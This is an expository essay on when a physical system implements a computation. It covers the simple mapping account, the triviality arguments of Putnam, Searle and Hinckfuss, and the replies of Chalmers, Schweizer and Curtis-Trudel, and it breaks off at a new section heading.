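# When a physical system counts as running a computation: triviality arguments and limits on the complexity of interpretation maps

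## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

In the philosophy of computing, implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it runs. A laptop that is sorting a list of names implements a sorting program, and many cognitive scientists think that a brain also implements some program. The mathematical theory of computation, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others created in the 1930s, does not cover this relation, because its theorems are about machines defined as abstract objects. It therefore leaves open what must be true of a physical system for it to perform a mathematically defined computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation.

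Most people have firm opinions about which physical systems clearly compute and which clearly don't. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, puts smartphones, laptops and human brains in the first group and buckets of water, rocks and solar systems in the second, and remarks that this division is harder to justify than it looks. Part of the difficulty is that computers can simulate nearly anything. Meteorologists run programs that track hurricanes, but the success of such a program does not make the hurricane a computer.

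### Finite automata and their traces

The simplest abstract machine of any use is the finite automaton. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a transition rule that fixes the next state for every combination of a state and an input. (Many automata also have outputs, which can wait.) A push-button lamp is a familiar example. Its automaton has the states 0 and 1, the inputs "wait" and "press", and this rule:

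| State now | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | 0 |
| 0 | press | 1 |
| 1 | wait | 1 |
| 1 | press | 0 |

An inputless automaton's next state depends only on its present state. Holding the lamp's input at "press" produces an inputless automaton with two transitions, 0 → 1 and 1 → 0. The starting state determines every later state, and an automaton with a finite number n of states must return to an earlier state within n steps and repeat the same cycle from then on.

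A computation's trace is the sequence of states it passes through on one run. If the toggle starts in state 0, its trace is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A trace contains less information than the automaton it comes from. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) gives the example of an automaton with the transitions A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever, so its trace is identical to that of a machine with only those two states. The trace doesn't show what the larger automaton does in state C, or even that it has a state C.

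Theorists also use richer machines, especially the Turing machine, which adds an unlimited tape for reading and writing symbols. Real computers have limited memory, so a finite automaton can in principle describe any of them. The description is unwieldy, though, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states.

### Physical states and the maps that interpret them

Physicists describe a system by its state space, the set of all complete conditions the system could be in. For a gas of N particles in classical mechanics, a complete condition consists of three position coordinates and three momentum components for each particle. These 6N numbers specify one point in a space of 6N dimensions, and the system moves along a path through that space over time. Philosophers in this debate call each point in this space a maximal state because it leaves out no physical detail. A coarser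 condition, such as "this wire is above one volt", corresponds to a region of the space, and the maximal states in that region may differ in every other respect.

An interpretation map is a function that assigns computational states to the physical states of a system. Standard physics gives most systems a continuum of states, while an automaton has a handful, so the map has to put very many physical states under one label, and it may leave some with no label at all. Given such a map, which it is convenient to write as f, the simple mapping account of implementation is short enough to state in full:

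> A physical system implements a computation over a period of time if and only if there is an interpretation map f such that, whenever the system goes from physical state p to physical state q during that period, the computation's transition rule takes f(p) to f(q).

We can get from p to a computational state one step later in two ways. Letting the physics run for a step and then interpreting the result gives f(q). Interpreting p first and then applying the transition rule T gives T(f(p)). The account requires that f(q) = T(f(p)) at every step. If the automaton has inputs, the map must also pair physical events, such as a pulse on a wire, with the inputs in the table.

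"There is a map" allows any sort of map, and "whenever" covers only the transitions the system actually goes through, with no condition on what it would have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account goes back to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith named it in 2009. Chalmers reads Putnam as requiring that being in p *causes* the system to go into q, which is a stronger demand than that q comes next.

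### A toggle circuit

Suppose a small circuit has an output wire whose voltage lies between 0 and 1.2 volts. The circuit contains a clock, and at each tick the output flips if the voltage on a second wire, the input, is high. An engineer holds the input high and measures output voltages of 0.07, 1.14, 0.11 and 1.09 volts at four successive ticks.

Let f assign 0 to every state of the circuit in which the output is below 0.2 volts and 1 to every state in which it is above 1.0 volts, and leave the states in between unlabelled. The four measurements become 0, 1, 0, 1. The step from 0.07 to 1.14 volts becomes 0 → 1, the step from 1.14 to 0.11 volts becomes 1 → 0, and the last step is 0 → 1 again. These transitions are all in the automaton's table, so over these ticks the circuit implements the inputless toggle. The map ignores nearly everything about the circuit, including the position of every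 electron, and gives 0.07 and 0.11 volts the same label. Designers deliberately leave a gap between the two voltage bands so that a little electrical noise cannot turn one label into the other. The voltage passes through this gap between ticks, so the choice of when to measure is also part of the interpretation.

Some maps fail. If we instead set the dividing line at 0.1 volts, with 0 below it and 1 above, the same measurements become 0, 1, 1, 1, and the automaton has no transition from 1 to 1. Once we fix a map, we can check by measurement whether the circuit conforms to the automaton. But the simple mapping account does not specify a map. It requires only that some map succeed, so the failure of one map does not count against the claim that the circuit runs the automaton.

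The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we assign 0 to the temperatures T and T+2, and 1 to T+1 and T+3, the rock's history becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and every step is in the toggle's table. Taken literally, the account implies that the rock has run the same computation as the circuit. Putnam later argued for a far more general result, that every ordinary open system implements every inputless finite automaton.

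### Why anyone wanted so liberal an account

The simple mapping account has real attractions. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, lists its minimalism, neutrality and generality, since it takes over the mathematical theory of computation as it stands and adds no substantial assumptions. It is exact, because one can check each step of any proposed map against the transition rule. It also applies unchanged to every kind of machine, because finite automata, Turing machines and programs all have states and rules for moving between them. Finally, it doesn't restrict what a system is made of, so relays, transistors and neurons all qualify if their physical changes map onto the steps of the computation.

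Philosophers of mind particularly wanted multiple realizability, which means that the same abstract structure can exist in many kinds of stuff. If mental states are computational states, then a human, a Martian and a robot could have the same thought despite having nothing physical in common. This idea rests on the computational theory of mind, which *Computational Theory of Mind* summarizes as the claim that the mind is a computing system. That claim implies that nervous systems implement computations, so the theory can have no more content than the notion of implementation it uses.

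Many defenders of the theory go further and hold that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers uses the name computational sufficiency for this thesis, and he thinks that the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on it. Combined with a notion of implementation on which a rock runs every automaton, it has the consequence that the rock has a mind, along with many of the properties characteristic of human thought. One would then have to accept that minds are everywhere or give up the thesis. (Chalmers himself does neither, since he rejects the claim about the rock.)

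Schweizer makes the argument with a bucket of water in place of the rock. He assumes that the bucket is not a mental system, that a certain computational architecture is fundamental to what makes a human brain a cognitive system, and that the bucket also implements that architecture under some map. These assumptions are consistent until we add the sufficiency thesis, which says that anything implementing the architecture is thereby a mind. Schweizer would drop that thesis and keep the simple mapping account. He points out that other sciences have no tidy sufficient condition for being a brain or a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for being a mind. He thinks a theory of cognition should begin with the capacities that need explaining, such as language use and planning, which a bucket of water lacks.

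He seems right about the logic. But a permissive account faces a second objection, which does not depend on the sufficiency thesis. Suppose that a laptop takes about four times as long to sort a list of names when the list doubles in length. The natural explanation is that it runs selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the length, rather than mergesort, whose running time little more than doubles. If the same laptop also runs mergesort under some other map, this explanation fails because it depends on the laptop running one and not the other. Psychologists offer explanations of this form about brains. Schweizer's advice to start from the capacities excludes the bucket, which has none to explain, but it appears to help less when two rival programs both map onto one brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the worry to computer science, which studies which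 machines compute more functions than others and which algorithms are faster. If any object can count as running any computation, those distinctions make no difference to actual machines.

### Two measures of a map

Most defenders of computational explanation have responded by restricting which interpretation maps are allowed. Some of these restrictions limit how complicated the map can be, and "complicated" can mean two different things.

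One is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that specifies something. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), this measure does not include the time or memory the program uses. The other is running time, the number of elementary steps a program takes to get from input to answer. Computer scientists usually ask how that number grows with the length n of the input, and by convention they call a program efficient if the growth is at most polynomial, like n², and inefficient if it is exponential, like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method, for example, takes about n² steps. Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

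Multiplication also shows how a stored list can replace calculation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a person who has memorised the single-digit products; if she had also memorised the products of all two- and three-digit numbers, she could look up those answers instead of working them out. A list covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and fits in about 2.5 megabytes. The school method needs a program of perhaps a dozen lines, nine single-digit multiplications and some addition. For twenty-digit numbers, the program stays the same length and performs 400 single-digit multiplications, while the list would need about 10⁴⁰ entries.

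The list has a small description length, because description length is the length of the *shortest* specification and the dozen-line program can print the whole list. A list has a large description length only when its entries follow no pattern that a shorter program could exploit, as with a record of a million coin tosses. A short program can also be impractically slow. A program of a few lines can factor a forty-digit number by trying every possible divisor in turn, but running it may take 10²⁰ divisions.

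To discuss whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, Aaronson uses a list that contains the reply a particular person would give to every possible conversation history up to 10²⁰ bits long. The list would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle consult it. The computer would only look up each reply, without reasoning. If a compact program would give the same replies, the list has a short description despite its size, because that program could generate it.

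Both measures apply to interpretation maps, because a program can compute the label for a physical state. The toggle circuit's map is short and quick because it takes only two comparisons, "below 0.2 volts" and "above 1.0 volts". For a single fixed map like this one, the running time for a given reading is a fixed number of steps. Efficiency in the technical sense applies only to a family of maps, one for each size of the computation, because it describes how running time grows with that size.

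The same sort of freedom exists for values. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose utility function (a rule that scores states of the world by desirability) is defined on one model of the world. When a new model replaces the old one, he transfers the scores using a map from the new model's states to the old model's states. Without restrictions, this map could give any new state the score of any old one.

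## The arguments that everything computes everything

The rock in the morning sun is a single case, and a two-state toggle is about the easiest program there is. The general thesis goes by the name of unlimited pancomputationalism. It holds that every sufficiently complicated physical system implements every computation, and all of them at once. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, reconstructs the attack on computational explanation in two steps, from the simple mapping account to this thesis, and from the thesis to triviality. Written out with its premises, the argument is this:

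1. A suitable interpretation map is enough for implementation.
2. For every sufficiently complicated system and every computation, there is such a map.
3. So every sufficiently complicated system implements every computation.
4. If every such system implements every computation, then saying that a system implements a particular one tells us almost nothing about it.
5. So computational descriptions tell us almost nothing about physical systems.

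Putnam, John Searle and the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss argued in different ways that interpretation maps are easy to find. Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel are among the minority of critics who accept these maps but deny that they have damaging consequences.

If every physical system ran every computation, we couldn't use computations to predict or explain what particular systems do. Curtis-Trudel imagines a robot that crosses an obstacle course using a path-finding program. If we know which program it runs, we should be able to predict its route. But if it runs every path-finding program at once, and these produce different routes, we can't predict which one it will take. Whatever route it took, we could say afterward that it was running a program that produces that route. Explanations that compare systems fail in the same way. A psychologist may say that healthy people grasp objects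 accurately because their visual systems compute depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. But if the visual systems of people who grasp badly after a brain injury also compute this, it can't explain the difference between the two groups.

### Putnam's proof

Putnam published his proof in 1988, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, and Chalmers quotes its main steps. The proof assumes that an ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences reach, is in a different maximal state at every moment. Putnam calls this physical premise the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He argues that such a system is always receiving electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock, so its state never exactly repeats. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he grants the principle because a theorem about noncyclic systems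 alone would still be a strong result.

Suppose we divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, and let s2 through s7 be the corresponding sets for the next six minutes. Each set is a region of the rock's state space, and no two regions overlap, because the rock never returns to an earlier state.

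Suppose we want the rock to run an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps its trace is ABABABA. Putnam labels the regions s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A, and the regions s2, s4 and s6 as B. The rock is then in A for the first minute, in B for the second, and so on through the seventh, following the automaton's rule.

Nothing in the construction depends on this choice of automaton. An automaton with three states that follow each other in a circle needs only a different labelling of the same seven regions:

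| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

The method is always to write down the automaton's trace and use its states to label the rock's history, one label per interval. The noncyclical principle guarantees that no maximal state of the rock gets two different labels. If the rock had been in the same maximal state at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30, that state would belong to both s1 and s2, and the map would have to assign it both A and B, which no function can do.

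Chalmers argues that a state's label depends only on the rock's physical condition, and that we use clock times only to pick out the regions. Readers often misread the map as relying on the time of day to assign labels. The other common objection is that A is an unnatural grouping, because the states in s1 and s3 need share nothing but their label. Chalmers doubts that anyone can make this objection precise, because that would require an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

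So far the proof shows only that B *comes after* A. Putnam also wants to show that being in A *causes* the rock to go into B, so he imagines a mathematically omniscient being. The being knows that the rock is in A at some time t and knows the boundary condition at t, that is, the physical conditions where the rock meets its surroundings. Region A contains a vast number of maximal states, but Putnam argues, using a principle about physical continuity, that the boundary condition leaves only one of them possible. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at all later times, the being can calculate the rest of the rock's history and will find that B comes next. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to the later boundary conditions, and more generally that the proof concerns only what the rock did and not what it would have done in other circumstances.

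Putnam proved this theorem for inputless automata, and it doesn't fully extend to automata with inputs and outputs. A drinks machine takes in coins and gives out cans, and labelling a rock's states differently can't make the rock do the same. Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs is weaker. It says that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour, whatever that automaton's internal states are.

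A push-button lamp that starts unlit is lit after an odd number of presses. A two-state automaton has this behaviour, but so does a four-state automaton that counts presses as 1, 2, 3, 0, repeats the cycle, and lights the lamp in states 1 and 3. If someone presses a real lamp's button ten times, the lamp is in a different maximal state after each press, so we can label those states either 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, or 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2. Both labellings agree with what the lamp does. By the simple mapping account, the lamp has implemented both automata, even if no part of it counts to four.

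This result is less dramatic than the claim that a rock runs every computation, but it may do more harm to functionalism, the theory Putnam was attacking. Functionalists define a mental state by its role among inputs, outputs and other internal states. They included internal states because behaviour alone did not seem enough for a mind. If behaviour determines which automata a system implements, the internal states add nothing. Schweizer reports the charge that the computational theory of mind then collapses into a covert form of behaviourism.

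The weaker result also assumes that inputs and outputs are concrete things such as coins and cans. Schweizer notes that the mathematical theory of computation treats them as bare symbols and allows any interpretation, so the sunlight a rock absorbs could count as typed questions and the heat it gives off as answers. He objects that the person who decodes the radiation into sentences does the real cognitive work. His objection seems right, and it also applies to elaborate labels for internal states.

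### Searle's wall

John Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument. He starts by comparing computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states to which we can assign 0s and 1s, and one cognitive scientist had suggested that a group of trained pigeons could peck its way through the steps of a Turing machine. Searle thinks this should have alarmed defenders of the computational theory, because if the physics matters only in so far as it lets us assign the symbols, then we can assign them to anything.

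Searle's best-known example is that, on the textbook definition of computation, "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program". His reason is that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same formal structure as WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. On this reasoning, a big enough wall would implement every program, including any that a brain implements. Searle doesn't construct the map from the wall's movements to the program or prove that there is one.

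Searle then argues separately that computation is relative to an observer, a point he considers deeper. Hearts pump blood and green leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone says about them, but a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it as one. He compares this with chairs. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only when somebody uses it or regards it as a chair. Shop-bought computers raise no difficulty because they have users. A brain has no outside user, and Searle suspects that people who say the brain computes are tacitly assuming a homunculus, a little observer, inside it.

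The two claims are in some tension. The simple mapping account doesn't mention observers, so if there is a map from the wall to WordStar, the wall implements WordStar whether or not anyone has thought of the map. If implementation instead requires somebody to assign the symbols, the wall didn't implement WordStar until someone assigned them. Searle is probably best read as deriving the universal claim from a definition he doesn't accept, while holding the claim about observers himself.

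Searle also concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the universal result, though people who cite the wall tend to leave this out. He suggests that such a definition might include causal relations among program states, the possibility of programming and controlling the mechanism, and its situation in the real world. He thinks none of this helps, because a state would still be computational only relative to an interpretation.

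Searle may not be able to concede this much and keep the rest of his position. He argues that computation depends on an observer because we define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s. If we defined them by their causal organisation instead, computers would be more like carburettors, and whether a brain has the right organisation would be a matter of fact. Searle replies that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material that has it. But being a pump adds no causal powers to heart muscle either, and he accepts that hearts really are pumps.

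### Hinckfuss's pail and the reach of the three arguments

The oldest of these arguments began as a remark that Hinckfuss made in a discussion in 1978, which William Lycan reported in print in 1981. Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water standing in the sun. Convection currents circulate in the water, bacteria breed, and enormous numbers of molecules collide. With so much activity, the water might by chance go through the steps of the program that a human mind runs, if only for a short while. If it did, functionalists would apparently have to say that the water had a mind during that time.

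The pail, the wall and the rock often appear side by side as if they made the same point. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, for example, credits Putnam and Searle jointly with the claim that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Their arguments differ a good deal in scope and in strength:

| Argument | Which systems | Which computations | On what grounds |
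|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail | A pail of water in the sun | A human mind's program, for a short time | So much molecular activity that chance might do it |
| Searle's wall | Any sufficiently complex object | Any program | The wealth of patterns among the molecules, without a proof |
| Putnam's theorem | Every ordinary open system | Every inputless finite automaton, for as long as one likes | A proof from noncyclical behaviour |

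It is natural to use Putnam's theorem to support the claim about the wall. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* describes a talk in which the philosopher Mark Sprevak did this. He described the wall as so complicated inside that it quite likely contains the activity pattern of a computer running Microsoft Word, then used Putnam's argument to show that this is likely.

Putnam's theorem only partly supports the claim that the wall runs WordStar. A word processor responds to keystrokes and displays text, and the wall does neither. The theorem shows at most that the wall runs one session of WordStar with every keystroke fixed in advance, just as we turned the lamp into an inputless automaton by holding its input at "press". The wall's complexity doesn't matter for that session, because the proof requires only that the system go through enough different states in succession, which a pebble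 also does.

The pail argument doesn't depend on chance either. Suppose we fix the interpretation map before we look at the water, and each step then has an even chance of agreeing with the program. The probability that a hundred steps in a row agree is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, and a human mind's program presumably takes far more than a hundred steps. A functionalist could accept that such an event is possible, just as physicists accept that all the air in a room might by chance collect in one corner. If we choose the map after looking at the water, agreement is certain. The pail example probably sounds plausible because we imagine the water's history first and the map second.

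### Newman's objection

Schweizer mentions that Jack Copeland supplied the proof Searle had left out, in 1996, and recognised it as essentially an old objection in new notation. The mathematician Max Newman had raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell held that we learn from physics only the *structure* of the world outside our minds, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or their relations are. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because for any given structure, any collection with the right number of members has some relation on it with that structure.

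Suppose someone tells you that the five people in the next room stand in a relation with the structure of a queue, in which one is first, another is directly after, and so on to the fifth. If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, this is true of any five people, because listing their names in any order gives such a relation. So you learn only that there are five of them. You would learn something more about them if you heard that they were lined up by height.

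The computational version uses a technique from mathematical logic called Push-Through, which Curtis-Trudel sets out. Let f pair each of a system's physical state types with exactly one state of the computation, and let T be the computation's transition rule. Now define an arrow between physical state types as follows:

> s → s′ if and only if T(f(s)) = f(s′).

The physical state types have the computation's structure because we define the arrow between them to match the computation's transitions. This requires only that there be as many types as computational states, and physical systems have so many maximal states that we can always group them into the required number of types.

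Strictly, this is not implementation under the simple mapping account, which concerns what the system does next. The arrow we defined may run from s1 to s3 when the rock actually goes from s1 to s2. Putnam's proof avoids this gap because it keeps succession in time as the physical relation and adjusts the grouping of states to fit. Its assumption is slightly stronger, since the system must pass through at least as many distinct stages as the trace has steps, not just have enough states. But Newman's objection applies to both arguments. If we can freely choose the relation or the grouping, the claim that an object runs a certain program amounts only to a claim about how many states it has or goes through. The claim regains content when we specify which relation or grouping we mean.

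### Granting the maps and denying the conclusion

Schweizer's rejection of the sufficiency thesis resolves the problem of the bucket, as we saw, but not the problem of two rival programs for a single brain. To address the second problem, he argues that when scientists use computation to explain a particular kind of system, they should consider only what he calls explanatory/causal mappings. For a drinks machine, the inputs have to be real coins, the outputs real cans, and the states in between the ones the engineers built to lead from coin to can. For a brain, the states have to be ones that figure in neuroscience's account of how it produces behaviour. Mappings that use electron spins or cosmic rays in the skull also exist, but this restriction excludes them.

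Such a map would make testable predictions. Suppose psychologists come to believe that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an internal language, and they have a map between these sentences and neural states. The brain should then go into whichever neural state the map pairs with the program's next state. The theory would have to predict both the person's speech and the intervening brain activity correctly. This also answers Putnam's charge of behaviourism, because scientists could no longer insert whatever internal program they liked between input and output.

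This answer depends mostly on the causal requirement, and Schweizer's opponents have proposed much the same requirement. They make it part of the definition of implementation, whereas he makes it a condition on explanation, so the useless maps still count as implementations but nobody has any reason to mention them. This makes little practical difference to a working neuroscientist. Schweizer also says there is no reason to think that only the language-of-thought map would satisfy the requirement.

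The difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar system has a mind. Schweizer thinks this question has no sharp answer, since mental capacities vary by degrees from amoebas through insects and birds to humans. That view is defensible, but it is a substantial claim about minds, and someone who believes there is a fact about whether a given system is conscious won't accept it merely to avoid Putnam's theorem.

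Schweizer argues against both sides that many of the computations scientists attribute to brains don't meet even the simple mapping account. For example, one neural circuit converts signals that encode eye velocity into signals that encode eye position. Scientists say that it computes an integral, but they don't specify the steps. Without steps, there are no intermediate computational states for a map to assign to the brain activity between input and output. It would therefore be odd to worry about too many internal programs here, since the theory doesn't specify any.

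Curtis-Trudel is willing to accept that everything computes everything. He treats implementation as a relation among a physical system, a computation and a *labelling scheme*, which is an interpretation map in two stages. It first groups maximal states into types and then gives each type a computational label. He models this on an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If I hand you a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, you can't answer until you know whether I mean cards or complete packs. The pile contains fifty-two cards but only one pack, and with some ingenuity we could find things in it to count that yield almost any number. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial. Once we settle what to count, the answer is a matter of fact, and the other numbers are answers to different questions.

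In the same way, he argues, a rock implements every automaton, but each one only relative to a different scheme. Engineers and scientists have reasons to prefer particular schemes. Chip designers build circuits with a stable low voltage near zero and a stable high one of about two or three volts, so it makes sense to group the circuit's states by those voltages. A scheme for the visual system will refer to things like firing rates. A wall has none, so that scheme doesn't apply to it. Relative to a suitable scheme, the robot runs one path-finding program and we can predict its route.

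For the toggle circuit this seems correct, because once we fix the voltage bands, the measurements can contradict our predictions. Putnam's rock is a harder test. Curtis-Trudel says that under the alternating scheme we can still predict that A will follow B, and that the only trouble is that the prediction is unilluminating. But to know that the rock is in B, we have to recognise its present state as a member of s2, s4 or s6, and we obtained those regions by recording where the rock went. From 12:07 onwards the rock is in states that the map doesn't label. So the scheme predicts nothing that wasn't already in the record, and we can't fix it in advance, because we need the full seven-minute record to write it down.

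Curtis-Trudel could give a better answer. He compares choosing a scheme to fitting a curve to data, where we trade off accuracy against simplicity and give credit for success with new cases. A polynomial of degree six can pass exactly through any seven points taken at different times, but it will usually miss the eighth. Putnam's map has the same fault. The comparison explains well what is wrong with the map, but the explanation has little to do with context. Simplicity and success with new cases count in favour of a scheme in nearly every scientific setting, so they look like general restrictions on maps, which Curtis-Trudel had hoped to avoid.

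He also has trouble with comparisons between different kinds of system. Suppose that the best schemes for laptops group states by voltage and the best schemes for brains group them partly by chemistry. He accepts that neither then computes relative to the other's scheme, and advises researchers to be explicit about which scheme they are using. But the computational theory of mind was supposed to let us say that a brain and a robot run the *same* program. That requires one scheme for the brain and another for the robot, and if the scheme may change with the object, there is also one for the wall. We need some reason to accept the schemes for the brain and the robot and reject the wall's, and "it depends on what we are investigating" doesn't provide one when we are investigating what all three have in common.

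The analogy with counting is weakest for minds. The number of things in a pile depends on what we want to count, which troubles no one, but whether a wall is in pain presumably doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Curtis-Trudel takes no position on whether some labelling schemes are privileged in a deeper sense than being useful. His reply can therefore defend the explanations that engineers and psychologists give, but anyone who holds that running the right program is enough for a mind still has to say which maps qualify.

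## Requiring the right behaviour in circumstances that did not occur

Putnam built his map for the rock from one seven-minute history, which it fits perfectly. The toggle circuit does more than fit one history, because whenever an engineer sets its output low and holds the input high, the output will go high at the next tick, however it came to be low. Chalmers makes this reliability a condition on implementation. In his definition, "if the system is in state p, it goes into state q" is a strong conditional, meaning that the system *would* go into q however it came to be in p. He compares it with the law of gravity, which holds for any two masses under any circumstances. If two bodies exerted a force on each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law.

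### Two ways the rock fails

The rock's transitions aren't reliable. From 12:02 to 12:03 it is in region s3, which Putnam labels A, and it then passes into s4, which he labels B. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and gone into some other maximal state, quite possibly one that lies in none of the seven regions. The proof doesn't show that this state would have been a B. Putnam can't ignore such disturbances, because his proof relies on outside influences to guarantee that the rock never returns to an earlier state.

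The second failure concerns transitions that never took place. The automaton that alternates between A and B also has the transitions C → D and D → E. The rock's history supplies regions for A and B only, so nothing in the rock corresponds to C. We could pick some states the rock never entered and label them C, but we would have no reason to think that the rock would go from them into states labelled D. In elementary logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so "whenever the rock is in C, it goes into D" would be true simply because the rock is never in C. A strong conditional is not true merely because its first half is false.

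Chalmers therefore revises the definition for inputless automata roughly as follows:

> A physical system implements an inputless automaton if there is an interpretation map f from its physical states onto all the automaton's states such that, for every transition P → Q in the automaton's table, if the system were in a physical state p with f(p) = P, that would cause it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

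Every line of the table now needs a physical counterpart, including lines that play no part in the actual run.

Putnam had anticipated an objection of this kind, based on the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of causation, which requires that if the rock had *not* been in A, it would not have gone into B. Assessing that claim means asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the rock isn't in A, and Putnam complained that similarity between possible worlds is even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. The strong conditional doesn't need a measure of similarity, because it covers all the situations in which the system is in p, whether or not they resemble the actual one.

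This answers Putnam's complaint, but requiring the condition to hold in all situations is too strict for real machines. The toggle circuit, for example, won't flip in a furnace. Chalmers allows that the condition might cover only most situations, or might exempt extraordinary environments, but he doesn't say which environments count as extraordinary. This leaves the account somewhat vague, though less so than Putnam feared. The vagueness hardly matters for the rock, since a passing cloud is an ordinary circumstance.

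### A clock and a dial

The rock fails the stricter test, but Chalmers himself shows that an object with a clock and a dial as well passes it. A *clock* is any part of a system that reliably goes through a long sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is any part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is put into. Neither is rare, and he suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial.

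His claim is that every physical system containing a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton. Write [i, j] for the condition in which the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is at position j. Because the clock advances and the dial stays put, the physics is always

> [i, j] → [i + 1, j].

Suppose we want the system to run the automaton with the transitions A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E, and let E lead to A so that the table is complete. The dial is actually at position 1. We label [1, 1] as A and continue along the automaton's path from there. This never reaches C, so we label [1, 2] as C and continue from there in the same way:

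| Clock state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | A | B | A |

All five states now have physical counterparts. The state A, for instance, corresponds to the group containing [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [4, 2] and [6, 2]. From each member of that group the clock moves on to a condition labelled B, however the system got there. (The sixth column needs a seventh, to which we'll return.)

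The general proof is short. Let T be the automaton's transition rule, and let Tⁱ(q) be the state it reaches from q after i steps. Use a dial with as many positions as the automaton has states, pair each position j with a different state q_j, and define

> f([i, j]) = Tⁱ⁻¹(q_j).

The mapping f meets both requirements of the revised definition. Every state of the automaton appears as a label, because f([1, j]) = q_j. Every transition is correct, because one tick takes [i, j] to [i + 1, j], whose label, Tⁱ(q_j), is T applied to the label of [i, j]. Chalmers's own procedure uses fewer dial positions, because it starts a new one only when some state has not yet appeared, as in the table.

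The conditionals may still fail for the clock's last state, if it has one, because we know nothing about what follows that state. He avoids this problem by assuming that the clock has an infinite sequence of states, and thinks that most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.

So an only slightly weaker form of Putnam's result still holds. The dial never has to move, as long as the clock would have carried the system through the labels C, D, E and so on if somebody had set the dial to position 2.

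Chalmers concludes that the fault lies with inputless automata, whose whole structure is a few paths that may join but never branch. He thinks this is the wrong kind of structure to describe a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person does in a lifetime, but the person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

However, some people have no working senses and can't move, yet may still think. He replies that such a person's visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it. We can draw the boundary of the automaton further in and count signals arriving at the cortex as its inputs. The person then implements an automaton with inputs, even though none are arriving now.

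### Why inputs block the trick

A parity checker reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It is the same automaton as the push-button lamp, except that the states are called *even* and *odd*, and the inputs "wait" and "press" are called 0 and 1.

Suppose we try to interpret a clock as a parity checker. At each tick somebody either taps the case, which counts as a 1, or leaves it alone, which counts as a 0. The taps don't affect the mechanism, but for any single run we can still find a map from clock states to checker states. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the checker goes through *even, odd, odd, even*, so we give these labels to the first four clock states. On the simple mapping account, this is enough for the clock to count as running the parity checker.

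The strong conditionals also cover taps that did not occur. The first clock state is labelled *even*. If the next input is 0, the system must go into a state labelled *even*, and if it is 1, into a state labelled *odd*. But the clock goes into the same second state in both cases, so that state would need both labels, and a map can assign it only one.

A cleverer grouping of states doesn't help, because whichever physical state we label *even* or *odd*, its successor needs both labels. Adding a dial doesn't help either, because the taps don't move it. In general, a system whose next state doesn't depend on its input can implement only automata with the same property.

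The same difficulty defeats Putnam's construction for systems with the right inputs and outputs. Putnam labels the states the system goes through in response to the inputs it actually receives, and Chalmers points out that this doesn't guarantee the right state transitions for other inputs.

### A record of every input

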